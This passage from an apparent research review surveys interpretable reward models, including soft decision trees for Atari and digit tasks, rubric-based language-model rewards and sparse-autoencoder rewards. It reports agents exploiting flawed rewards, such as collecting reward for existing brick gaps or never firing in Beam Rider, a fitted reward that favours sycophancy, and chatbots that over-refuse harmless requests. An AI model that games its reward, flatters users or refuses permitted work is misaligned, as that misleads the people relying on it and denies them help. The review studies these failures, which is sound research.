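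Hardening the tree reduced accuracy more in the larger task. On held-out comparisons with all ten digits, the interpolation tree's accuracy fell from 90.8% with soft output to 81.8% with hard output. The network's accuracy was 92.4%. Training fits the soft reward but not the hard reward, which is a different function.

The small tree is easier to read than most image models. To draw a node, Kalra and Brown start with a blank image, switch on one pixel at a time, and record how much the routing probability changes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the pixels, so the picture shows the exact order of the weights. The first node separates 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s, using pixels in the lower centre. One node below it separates 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke, and the other separates 0s from 3s by the left curve of the 0 and the middle cusp of the 3. Each digit ends up with its own leaf and a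 reward close to the true value, although the comparisons included no digit labels. The pictures from a second tree, trained directly on digit labels, were no clearer.

The tree for ten digits was harder to interpret. Its first node roughly separates upright digits from round ones, but 2s, 3s and 8s go both ways depending on the handwriting, so no single path gives the reward for a 3. Kalra and Brown report some noticeable trends but say it is hard to tell exactly how the tree routes its inputs. The tree has only 15 nodes, fewer than the roughly 20 leaves of the aircraft trees, but each node that splits the inputs uses 784 pixels instead of one named feature.

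### Missing bricks and yellow flashes

The last tests used two Atari games: Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and Beam Rider, where the player shoots enemy ships. The input was four consecutive video frames of 84 by 84 pixels. A weighted sum of pixels is too weak for this input, so each of the three nodes contained a small convolutional network that slid a 7 by 7 filter across the frames, applied a simple nonlinear function and took a weighted sum of the results.

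A picture of individual pixels can't explain such a node, so Kalra and Brown sorted game states by their probability of going left and looked at the states at both ends of the list. They call the sorted list a synthetic trace.

In Breakout, the tree sent screens with more bricks missing to one side and screens with few missing to the other. The true reward is given only at the moment the ball hits a brick, but the researchers found no sign that the tree recognised a hit. It rewarded the gaps in the wall, which is causal confusion. It is also silent misalignment, because knocking out bricks early is a good strategy under both rewards. Late in the game, however, an agent can collect the learned reward for existing gaps without hitting any more bricks.

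In Beam Rider, one node sent states where a shot was about to hit an enemy to a reward of 1, and states where it had just hit to a reward of 0. A hit makes a yellow flash, and so does losing a life. The tree apparently treated every flash as a lost life. Agents trained on this reward moved to one end of the screen, stayed alive and never fired. Agents trained on a network's reward did the same. This failure is obvious from how the agents play, but signs of it were visible in the tree's traces before training.

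The network was T-REX, a method from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). The table compares game scores by interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of a few unusually good or bad runs. Some of the trees were trained with an added penalty, explained below.

| Game | Tree, soft | Tree, hard | Tree with penalty, soft | Tree with penalty, hard | T-REX |
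|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 12.8 | 16.6 | 29.3 | 15.0 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 30.2 | 7.6 | 254.9 |

T-REX was well ahead on both games. On Breakout, the best tree had a higher ordinary mean than T-REX (83.5 versus 58.3), but the tree's standard deviation was 131, so a few very good runs account for its higher mean.

The network is also a weak baseline in Kalra and Brown's experiment. In the 2019 paper, T-REX averaged 221 on Breakout and 3,336 on Beam Rider, though with a different algorithm for training the agent. Its Beam Rider demonstrations averaged 686, and both kinds of reward in Kalra and Brown's experiment produced agents that scored far below that. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a tree compares with a network that works well.

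Kalra and Brown added a penalty to deal with leaves that no input reached. In the first Breakout tree, two of the four leaves were never reached, so only one split separated any inputs. The penalty, taken from *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017), pushes each node to send about half of its inputs each way. It improved agents' performance on Breakout but worsened it on Beam Rider. An even split may not match any distinction people care about. Successful shots are rare, for example, so a node that separates them from everything else should split its inputs unevenly.

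### The price of soft output

In each game the best tree result came from soft output, although hard output did slightly better than soft on Breakout without the penalty. Kalra and Brown see a tension between giving an agent a reward that changes gradually, which helps it learn, and taking the reward from one leaf, which a person needs in order to trace it to a few decisions. They suspect the hard rewards were too sparse. A tree with two live leaves gives an agent only two different rewards, whereas its soft version also gives a range of rewards between them.

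Frosst and Hinton had faced the same choice with image classifiers. Averaging over the leaves made their classifier slightly more accurate, but explaining its output then involved every node in the tree, and the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth, so they used hard output. In a tree of depth 4, a hard reward depends on the four nodes along one path, while a soft reward depends on all 15.

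For the Atari trees, though, the difference is between two nodes and three. Understanding what the three nodes detect is a greater obstacle than working out the soft reward from them, which takes only a calculator.

### Is a convolutional node readable?

In the extreme case, a tree has one node and two leaves, with rewards 0 and 1, and the node contains an arbitrarily large network $f$. The soft reward is then the logistic function of $f(x)$. This is a deep reward model with its output restricted to between 0 and 1, and writing it as a tree makes it no easier to interpret. The tree form helps only to the extent that each node is simpler than the whole function.

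An Atari node has a single convolutional layer, so it is far from that extreme. But even with one filter, the layer turns the frames into a 39 by 39 grid of numbers, each with its own weight. The node does poorly by Lipton's criteria, because nobody could simulate it by hand and its 1,521 weights apply to filter outputs that have no names. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) takes a similar view of trees whose nodes receive hidden features from a network, and says that separate explanation methods are needed to interpret those features.

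Interpreting a node from a synthetic trace, for example as "this node detects missing bricks", is a guess based on the screens at the two ends of a list, and those screens may also differ in other ways, such as the score or the time played. The guess can be checked by editing the image, as Michaud and colleagues did with their networks. If adding a yellow flash to an ordinary Beam Rider screen switches the node, the flash is the cause.

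Sorting states also works with anything that outputs a number, including a deep network's reward. The T-REX paper had already shown the states with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. The tree adds a sorted list for each of its three decisions, whereas a network has one list for the final score. This helps in finding errors like the flash, which concerned one branch, but it is a smaller advantage than being able to read the reward.

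### Sharper splits

Most other work on differentiable trees concerns policies and classifiers, and much of it is meant to simplify the nodes. Silva and colleagues trained soft trees as policies, then converted them into ordinary trees by keeping only the largest weight in each node. This simplifies the tree more than Kalra and Brown's hard output, which picks one leaf but keeps every weight. The conversion lowered the score from 500 to 499.5 on a version of CartPole and from 97.9 to −88 on a lunar landing task.

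Silva and colleagues also asked 15 people to predict a policy's decisions from a converted tree, a list of rules or a simplified network. People were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated them as more usable. This is evidence that trees are readable when each node tests one named feature, which the nodes of the image trees don't do.

Simplifying the tree during training avoids a sudden conversion at the end. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) uses nodes that make a yes-or-no decision on a single feature, but calculates gradients as if the decision were soft. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (Yang, 2026) keeps the soft splits and penalises spreading a node's weight across many features. If $\rho_j$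 is feature $j$'s share of a node's total absolute weight, the effective number of features is $1/\sum_j\rho_j^2$, which is 1 if one feature has all the weight and 64 if 64 features share it equally.

On small images of digits with 64 pixels, the penalty reduced the number of inputs each node combines from 45 to 9, and accuracy rose slightly, from 92.3% to 94.6%. On a table of 13 wine measurements, the number fell from 8.9 to 1.5 and accuracy fell from 100% to 93.9%. The penalty helps a reader more with the wine tree because its inputs have names, while the digit tree still has 63 nodes that each combine about nine pixels.

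### Distilling a network into a tree

Frosst and Hinton improved a tree another way, by training it to imitate a neural network. A tree of depth 8 trained on the correct labels recognised 94.5% of handwritten digits. The same kind of tree reached 96.8% when its training targets also included the predictions of a network with 99.2% accuracy.

Researchers now often distil policies in this way. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) turned a heating controller into trees with 3 to 31 nodes. Trees grown one node at a time came closer to the original controller than full trees with the same number of nodes. In full trees, a change near the top can disrupt everything below it. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that extracts ordinary decision trees from networks in polynomial time, using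 the networks' internal structure as well as their outputs.

Kalra and Brown suggest taking reward networks known to cause bad behaviour and distilling them into trees, but nobody seems to have published the experiment. A tree should be easier to train by distillation than from preference comparisons, because the network provides a number for every state, while a comparison provides one bit for two whole trajectories.

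The value of the distilled tree would depend on which model the agent trains on. If the agent trains on the tree, a person can read the actual reward, and any disagreement with the network matters only if the network was right. If the agent trains on the network, the tree is a post hoc explanation, and Rudin's objection applies. In the reward that made a robot arm spin, speed hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, so a small tree fitted to ordinary states could leave speed out and still imitate the network almost perfectly. An engineer would read the tree, find nothing wrong and train the agent on the network. The engineer could catch the error only if the states used for distillation included arms moving much faster than any in the training data.

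## Language-model rewards built from named criteria

The image trees were hard to read because their inputs had no names. For text, a language model can supply named inputs. A developer writes a rubric, which is a list of separately scored criteria such as "fulfils the request". A language model reads a prompt with its answer and gives a numerical score for each criterion. A simple rule, usually a weighted sum, then turns the scores into a reward.

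Here is a rubric with three criteria and two answers to the same risky request:

| | Fulfils the request | Helps someone do harm | Overstates certainty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | |
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.0 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

B wins 0.3 to 0.0. If the developer changes the weight on harm to −1, A wins 0.4 to 0.3. The two answers tie at a weight of −1.25. Someone who dislikes the outcome can dispute the weight on harm or A's harm score of 0.4.

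This is a linear reward model, so it has the limits of any weighted sum. For example, the weight on one criterion can't depend on the score for another. But its features are judgements about meaning, which nobody could compute from a text before language models existed.

### Thirteen criteria, then nineteen

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, had a language model score answers on 13 criteria, including factuality, readability and repetitiveness, and added the answer's length as another feature. They fitted one weight per feature to preference data, using logistic regression on the differences in score. They tried both GPT-3.5 and the smaller Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) as scorers. For comparison, they trained Flan-T5-XL as a standard reward model.

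With only 14 weights to fit, the result depends little on which comparisons are in the data. Go and colleagues trained two copies of each model on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. They used one copy to pick the best of up to 256 answers (16 with GPT-3.5), then measured how much the other copy's score for that answer differed. The two copies of each rubric model agreed much more closely than the two copies of the standard model, and about 500 comparisons were enough to make the rubric models consistent.

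They then compared each model's pick from 16 answers with a random answer from the same 16. On conversations with an assistant, the pick won 81% of the time with GPT-3.5 as the scorer, 74% with Flan-T5 and 59% with the standard reward model. On forum questions, the figures were 67%, 58% and 56%. The gap there between Flan-T5 and the standard model is well within the margin of error. The judge was another language model, Claude 2, so these figures don't measure what people would prefer.

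A criterion's name can mislead readers about what its weight means. With Flan-T5 as the scorer, the largest weight, 0.42, is on "fail-to-consider-context". This scale apparently runs opposite to its name, so the weight probably doesn't mean that people like answers that ignore the context. In the paper's examples, which use GPT-3.5, a correct answer about the Mona Lisa scores 2.6 on this criterion and an invented one scores −0.2. To interpret the table of weights, a reader also needs the wording of the scoring question.

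Fixed weights don't suit a chatbot that handles every kind of request, according to Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites harm and hardly at all in a maths question. Their model is ArmoRM, one of the two that Nadaf took apart. It scores 19 objectives, and a second network reads the prompt $x$ and sets the weight $g_k(x)$ of each objective:

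$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\big(r_k(x,y) - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big).$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The term with $\lambda_k$ corrects for length. Most of the objectives gave higher scores to wordier answers, so the method subtracts enough of the verbosity score from each objective's score to make their correlation zero on a reference dataset.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the RewardBench test, compared with 83.6 for the standard reward model that Wang and colleagues started from and 89.3 for one with 340 billion parameters, more than 40 times as many as ArmoRM. This is good evidence that a reward model can use named criteria without losing accuracy. Whether the criteria improve accuracy is unclear, because ArmoRM also learned from more than half a million examples with separate ratings for different objectives.

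ArmoRM is harder to interpret than its list of objectives suggests. The network that sets the objectives' weights has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about six million parameters. A person can see that safety got most of the weight on one prompt but can't work out how much it will get on the next. Each $r_k$ is also a linear function of the same final-layer features $h$ that a standard reward model uses, so for any one prompt the 19 objectives combine into a single set of weights on $h$. The objectives have separate meanings only because each was fitted to ratings of the criterion it is named after.

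### Rules for refusing

Named criteria can also correct a standard reward model instead of replacing it. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at OpenAI used them to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse requests. Human labels had caused problems. When ranking answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some annotators favoured answers with a US hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. In the evaluation, the first chatbot trained on the human safety data refused every request it should have fulfilled, and the researchers had to repair the data.

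Mu and colleagues break the safety policy into yes-or-no statements, for example that an answer contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. A language model judges each statement, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature. They then fit weights to rank synthetic answers in the order the policy requires, with a perfect refusal above a judgmental one and an answer containing forbidden content at the bottom. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

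A single weight on apologies can't reward them in refusals while penalizing them in most other answers, where they are out of place. Mu and colleagues therefore use a different list of features for each kind of request. They also add features that combine statements. For example, they compute the probability that an answer is an ideal refusal by multiplying the probabilities of the statements involved.

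During training, the chatbot's reward is this weighted sum plus the score of a standard reward model trained only on helpfulness, so part of the total is still opaque. The table shows how researchers on the team judged the resulting chatbots without knowing which was which.

| Training | No forbidden content | Did not refuse harmless requests | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
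| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The chatbot trained with human labels was the safest but refused about one harmless request in seven. The chatbot trained with rules was somewhat less safe but avoided most of those refusals. Its combined score was only 1.3 points higher than that of the chatbot trained for helpfulness alone, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so that comparison is less convincing.

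### Concept bottlenecks

Mu et al. and Go et al. both prompt a general-purpose language model to do the scoring. A concept bottleneck model instead learns its own scorer. It predicts a few named concepts from the input, then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone.

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, apply this design to rewards. Their model predicts ten concepts, including correctness, verbosity and safety, and, like ArmoRM, weights them according to the prompt. They trained it simultaneously on labels for which answer is better overall and labels for which is better on each concept.

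Labelling one pair of answers for each of the dataset's 63,967 prompts on all ten concepts would take about 640,000 judgements, so Laguna and colleagues have the program choose which concept labels to request. Suppose it gives a 50% chance that answer A is clearer than answer B. If the two are equally clear, the label is a coin flip and adds no information. But if half the models that fit the data so far give a 95% chance and the other half give 5%, one label rules out half of them. The method requests labels in the second case. It learned the concepts faster than random selection did, while accuracy on overall preferences stayed about the same.

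The experiment can't show whether ten concepts are enough to describe what people want. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the researchers generated the preference labels from a weighted sum of the same concepts. The true reward therefore had the form the model assumes, much as in the gridworld experiments with linear rewards.

### Where the criteria come from

Most rubric rewards use hand-written criteria and hand-set weights. Gaebler and colleagues cite *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2026 paper by Gunjal and others, as an example, and note that such rewards can be exploited during training. Hand-set weights can also disrupt training. The safety reward in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) sums four scores, and giving one of them four times the weight of the others made training unstable and the final results worse.

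Other researchers extract the criteria from preference data. Inverse Constitutional AI and WIMHF (short for "What's in my human feedback?") both start from recorded choices and look for plain-language descriptions that account for them. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) instead looks for features that describe the texts themselves, without using the choices, and only afterwards fits weights to the preferences. With as many features as Go and colleagues had, it predicted preferences about as well as their hand-written list, and with more features it did better.

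Criteria recovered from choices describe what annotators rewarded, including their mistakes. If annotators prefer answers with a US hotline number, a good method should return "gives a US hotline number" as a criterion. A developer can then see the criterion and set its weight to zero. But the method will miss any important behaviour that never came up in the comparisons. Criteria taken from a written policy can cover such behaviour, but only if its writers thought of it.

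### A constitution as a rubric

In September 2026, Gaebler and colleagues used written criteria on a much larger scale. They started from Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into 329 rubric items. Each item has a definition, a scale, a supporting quotation and notes for the scorer. One item concerns clever arguments for breaking an absolute rule. An answer gets 0 if it keeps to the rule, 1 if it wavers and 2 if it treats the argument as possibly decisive.

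A higher score on an item must always mean more of one behaviour, so that the item's weight has a clear meaning. Feedback can be too harsh or too soft, so the rubric has a separate item for each. This splits the scale at the best value, which is also how the small readable network solved the distance-20 problem, with one unit for "too far" and another for "too close".

The experiments use 89 of the 329 items. Gaebler and colleagues kept items whose scores varied enough between answers, along with any they wanted to adjust. The threshold was the information in a yes-or-no item that applies to 10% of answers. This filter saves a lot of scoring, but it can remove items for rare but serious faults. A yes-or-no item that applies to 2% of answers carries less than a third of the required information, however bad the behaviour is. Anyone using the rubric on other prompts would have to choose the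 items again.

They ran the whole procedure separately on three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B:

1. Collect several answers to each prompt that differ in the behaviours of interest, such as a full answer, a vaguer one and a refusal.
2. Have the model score every answer on the 89 items.
3. Show the model the full constitution and have it pick the best answer, then the best of the rest, until it has ranked them all.
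4. Fit one weight per item to the 800 rankings. The fit extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings, so the probability of picking an answer at each stage is proportional to the exponential of its reward.
5. Change the weights of interest, select the answer with the highest reward for each of a new set of prompts, and fine-tune the model to imitate those answers.

The last step uses supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The model is trained to imitate the best-scored answers from a fixed pool, with no search for new answers that would score higher. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when training strongly optimizes the rubric score.

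Gaebler and colleagues checked the fitted rewards against five neural reward models. On prompts that set helpfulness against harm, the rewards for Gemma and Qwen ranked answers much as the neural models did, but for GPT-OSS the rank correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45. Agreement was also lower on prompts about politics, sycophancy and gender. Gaebler and colleagues point out that agreeing with neural reward models isn't necessarily good, since those models have biases too. The comparison therefore can't show which ranking is right when the two disagree, but it does show that one constitution can produce noticeably different rewards when used with different language models.

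### Changing one weight at a time

The main test was whether changing a weight changes the matching behaviour and little else. For political lean, the researchers had a language model write 2,000 questions on 25 topics, and they kept seven of the topics, including abortion and guns, out of training. The rubric scores liberal and conservative argument separately. They raised the weight on one and lowered the weight on the other by the same amount, which gives

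$$r' = r_0 + \tfrac12\,\beta\,\sigma\,(g_{\text{conservative}} - g_{\text{liberal}}),$$

where $r_0$ is the fitted reward, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation over the candidate answers and each $g$ is a score. At $\beta=1$, an answer with one more point for conservative argument and one fewer for liberal argument gains one standard deviation of reward.

As $\beta$ rose, all three models gave more conservative answers, including on the seven topics they had not trained on. Gemma and Qwen covered at least the full range of political leanings in a set of existing models.

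The helpfulness test used requests where the more helpful of two recorded answers was also the less safe. Raising the weight on four helpfulness items made the models more helpful and more harmful, as expected from prompts with this trade-off. The result is useful because it shows that a developer can choose how much safety to trade for helpfulness without collecting new preference labels.

The two adjustments hardly interfered with each other. Changing the political weight left harmfulness fairly steady. Raising the helpfulness weight mostly kept the models in the same political order, although it moved some of the most conservative versions, especially of Gemma, towards liberal answers. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed broadly stable. The Qwen and GPT-OSS versions generally did worse than the original models on a test of following instructions, whatever the weights.

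Fine-tuning on conservative answers can be expected to make a model more conservative, so the more informative results are that the scores picked out the intended answers and that the side effects were small. Neither was guaranteed with 89 overlapping items, although the researchers had made the selection easy by instructing the model to write candidates that argued each side more or less strongly. There was only one training run per setting, and the reported margins of error cover the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs.

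### Sycophancy and biased labels

Whether an answer is sycophantic depends on what the model would have said without knowing the user's opinion, since praise for a good poem is not flattery. Gaebler and colleagues therefore have the scorer remove that opinion from the prompt, get a new reply from the model and compare it with the original. The original answer scores as sycophantic if its verdict is closer to what the user wanted to hear.

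Fein and colleagues could not remove sycophancy from a network's features without also penalising deserved agreement. The comparison with a fresh reply avoids this in principle, because it does not penalise agreement that would have happened anyway.

The fitted reward for Gemma had a positive weight on sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A readable reward should reveal errors like Gemma's, since anyone reading the weights can see that one has the wrong sign. Gaebler and colleagues then penalised both sycophancy and its opposite, disagreeing to look independent.

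Gaebler and colleagues measured the effect by having each model rate the same text out of five after the user said they liked it and again after the user said they disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. It also worked on written arguments when the training texts had been poems and maths solutions. Some of the gap remained even under the strongest penalty, which they attributed partly to the scorer because it sometimes gave the more sycophantic answer the lower sycophancy score.

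The gender test measures the effect of biased labels. The model reads a description of a person and recommends one of two jobs, one in which women hold at least 90% of the posts and one in which they hold at most 10%. Gaebler and colleagues altered a growing share of the preference labels until every label favoured the stereotype. Standard reward models reproduced the bias, and so did the chatbots trained on them. The bias also spread to film recommendations. The chatbots trained on the rubric rewards changed little.

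No weight on the discrimination item can favour stereotypes, because the item measures how far a recommendation changes when the scorer removes signs of the person's gender, but not in which direction. A shift towards the stereotype gets the same score as an equal shift away from it. Limited expressivity is usually a disadvantage, but here it protected the rubric models from learning a preference that the developer doesn't want. The same limit would exclude a legitimate preference if the rubric had no item for it. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) had already used rubrics to keep out unwanted preferences in decisions such as hiring and admissions, where models using rubric scores reduced disparities between groups and chose stronger cohorts.

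The setup of the comparison somewhat favours the rubric. Gaebler and colleagues fine-tuned the neural models on 400 pairs of job recommendations, all with the added bias. They fitted the rubric weights to 200 such pairs and 600 rankings from the other tests, to which they had not added bias. Those 600 rankings may account for part of the rubric's stability.

### Readable weights, opaque scores

The most serious objection to all these methods is that only the last step is readable. A person can see that harm has a weight of −2, but the harm score it multiplies (say, 0.4) comes from a network with billions of parameters. A critic could say that these methods move the unreadable part without making it smaller.

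Errors in the scores matter even when the weights are right. In the example with answers A and B, A loses because of its harm score of 0.4, but it would tie at 0.25 and win below that, so an error of just over 0.15 reverses the result. The effect of an error is proportional to the criterion's weight. An error of 0.1 in the harm score changes the reward by 0.2, as much as an error of 0.4 in the certainty score.

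Mu and colleagues measured how often such errors occur by checking four sizes of scorer against 518 answers labelled by hand. Accuracy on individual statements was 44% for the smallest scorer, 68% and 75% for the middle two, and 94% for the largest, a model comparable in size to GPT-4. The trained chatbot refused more harmless requests when the scorer was smaller, so the errors did affect its behaviour. When an answer needs 20 judgements, even the largest scorer would get all of them right for only about 27% of answers if its errors were independent.

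Some errors come from how the developer asks for the score. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) reports that a language model asked for a number between 0 and 1 nearly always returned 0, 0.5 or 1, which left many answers tied. The researchers switched to asking whether the answer follows the rule and using the probability of "yes" as the score. This failed when the rule was irrelevant to the prompt, such as a rule about animal protection applied to a question about cybercrime, because the model still had to divide its probability between "yes" and "no". They then allowed for rules that don't apply and used the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", so that an irrelevant rule scores close to zero.

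Overlapping criteria can make even correct scores hard to interpret. ArmoRM takes helpfulness and "correctness" from a dataset rated by people, and helpfulness and "truthfulness" from another rated by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues kept these objectives separate because the judges had used different instructions. But if two criteria nearly always agree, fitting can put a negative weight on a good quality, as with height and closeness in a linear model. Someone who sets the weights by hand may instead count a quality too heavily, since three versions of helpfulness with a weight of 1 each give helpfulness a total weight of 3.

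Overlap also makes the positive weight on sycophancy in Gemma's reward hard to interpret. Gemma may have ranked answers higher because they were sycophantic, or sycophancy may have accompanied some other quality that Gemma ranked highly and the rubric measured badly. We can't tell which from the weight alone. Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights, and got similar results. This constraint stops the reward from directly encouraging sycophancy in either case, but it doesn't explain the original positive weight.

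A criterion's score can also carry information unrelated to its name, which researchers call leakage. Suppose people prefer lists and the model has no concept for lists. A concept bottleneck model trained on preferences and concepts together can predict the preferences better by slightly raising the "clarity" score of every response that uses a list. If the increase is small, the model still predicts nearly all the clarity labels correctly. The weight on clarity then looks sensible to a reader, even though the reward favours lists through the clarity score.

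Laguna and colleagues mention this weakness of concept bottlenecks and report a related one. When they used features from Llama 3, which had probably seen the dataset during training, extra concept labels hardly improved the model. The features already contained the concepts, so the test could not measure how well the method learns them.

Scorers that only follow a prompt avoid this problem because they never train on the preference labels. Fitting the preferences can change the 14 weights of Go and colleagues or the 89 of Gaebler and colleagues, but not the scores. A general impression of a response can still affect every score. Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's objectives were strongly correlated with verbosity, which suggests that length had influenced ratings of qualities that have little to do with it.

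### Checking the scores

The best reply to the objection is that a person can read an answer and check its score on one narrow criterion, such as whether it contains an apology. Nobody can check a total reward of 8.3 this way. If the apology score is wrong, the developer knows which scoring prompt to rewrite and can leave the rest of the reward alone. Mu and colleagues also report that language models judge such specific criteria more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once.

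The weighted sum also limits the damage from a bad score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and overstating certainty has a weight of −0.5, an error in that score changes the reward by at most 0.5. A standard reward model has no such limit on how much a misplaced hedge or a list can change its score. This protection weakens as the rubric grows, because small errors add up. With 89 criteria, weights of 1 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the total has a standard deviation of about 0.94, almost the full range of one criterion.

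These replies succeed only as far as the scores match human judgement, which few of the papers measured. The most informative figure is the 94% accuracy reported by Mu and colleagues, but they adjusted the scoring prompts by hand on the same 518 answers, so accuracy on new answers is probably lower. *SAVeR$^2$* reports that detailed scoring guidelines brought a language model's scores significantly closer to human ones. Laguna and colleagues treated GPT-4o's labels as correct. Gaebler and colleagues refined their items by having language models score the same answers repeatedly and other language models inspect the results. Repeated scoring finds items that the scorer applies inconsistently, but a scorer can be consistently wrong, and a second language model may share its mistakes.

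A useful check would have people score a sample of answers on the criteria with the largest weights, without seeing the model's scores. The sample should include plenty of cases where each criterion applies, because if only 2% of answers help someone do harm, a scorer that always gives 0 is right 98% of the time. The raters should also score answers the chatbot gives after training, since an error in the scorer may affect few ordinary answers but many of those produced after training, as happened with the robot arm's reward for joint speed.

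## Language-model rewards built from sparse autoencoder features

A rubric can only score qualities that someone has already named. A sparse autoencoder instead learns features from a language model's internal activations, and a person or another model names them afterwards. Nobody has to write criteria or rate answers on each one, but the features may not match any human concept.

### Encode, keep the largest, decode

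At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a list of numbers, and a single number rarely means anything by itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the network has many more features than the list has numbers, so each feature is a pattern across several numbers, and any one text contains only a few features.

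Suppose the list has two entries but the network uses three features: apology, with the pattern (1, 0), legal advice, with (0, 1), and refusal, with (0.6, 0.8). A refusal of strength 5 gives the list (3, 4). Someone who looks only at the first entry can't tell this refusal from an apology of strength 3. An autoencoder that has learned the three patterns can:

1. Encode: compare the list with each pattern to get one score per feature. Here the scores are 3 for apology, 4 for legal advice and 5 for refusal.
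2. Keep the $K$ largest scores and set the others to 0. With $K=1$, only the 5 for refusal remains.
3. Decode: multiply each remaining score by its feature's pattern and add up the results. This gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), the original list.

In symbols, for a list $x$,

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b,$$

and training adjusts the two matrices and the offset $b$ to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Because only $K$ features can describe each text, researchers hope that training will give every recurring idea a feature of its own. But the loss measures only how well the autoencoder reconstructs the list, not whether its features mean anything.

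### SARM, a reward with 192 terms

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) build a reward model, SARM, on sparse autoencoder features in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They first train an autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama 3, using 50 million sequences of ordinary web text. They train it only on the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, to get features of whole sentences rather than single words.

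They then remove all the layers after the middle one, attach the encoder, and add a linear head:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

The head and the remaining layers train on about 80,000 preference comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, while the encoder stays frozen. *SparseRM (2025)* similarly puts a small reward head on autoencoder features related to preferences.

SARM's autoencoder has 16 times as many features as the list has entries, and it keeps 3 features active for every 64 entries. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the list has 4,096 entries, so there are 65,536 features, with 192 active at once. The score of one answer is therefore a sum of up to 192 terms, and the difference between two answers' scores can involve up to 384. If all the terms were about the same size, the ten largest would account for about 5% of a score.

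GPT-4o labelled the features by reading examples of text that activates them. Here are six of them with their weights:

| GPT-4o's label | Weight (ten-thousandths) |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| Guidance and support | +3.60 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |
| Risk-taking and consequences | −8.85 |

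Most of the weights have the sign one would hope for. These terms have names, unlike the contributions of layers, and a developer who disagrees with one can change its weight.

### Results on RewardBench 2

| Reward model | Parameters | Overall | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 4.3 billion | 73.6 | 91.3 | 79.6 |
| SARM, autoencoder trained on every token | 4.3 billion | 71.5 | 92.9 | 72.5 |
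| SARM, random layer in place of the encoder | 4.3 billion | 68.4 | 88.9 | 64.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 7.5 billion | 71.8 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7.5 billion | 66.5 | 82.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | not public | 72.3 | 87.3 | 85.4 |

SARM had the highest overall score of all the models that Zhang and colleagues compared, including some with 27 and 70 billion parameters. The fairest comparison is with Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2, since SARM's preference data come from the Skywork team. (Fein and colleagues tested a newer Skywork model.) SARM is 1.8 points ahead, but most of the lead comes from the Ties category, which covers questions with several right answers. Without Ties, SARM averages 72.4 and the Skywork model 71.7. In tests with a smaller Llama, changing only the number of features shifted the overall score by up to 1.3 points with no clear pattern, so a lead of this size is weak evidence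 that SARM is more accurate, though better evidence that it is no less accurate.

The comparison leaves out an ordinary linear head on the same shortened network. The closest substitute is the model with a random layer, which scores 5.2 points below SARM, so the pretrained features help. But this model still beats ArmoRM, and it slightly beats SARM on maths (64.5 against 63.9). A good benchmark score therefore doesn't show that the features are meaningful.

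The sum could also have fewer terms. In the smaller model, reducing the active features from 144 to 48 lowered the overall score only from 62.5 to 62.0. Zhang and colleagues kept 144 to balance interpretability with accurate reconstruction, but someone who has to read the terms might prefer 48.

### Turning up a safety feature

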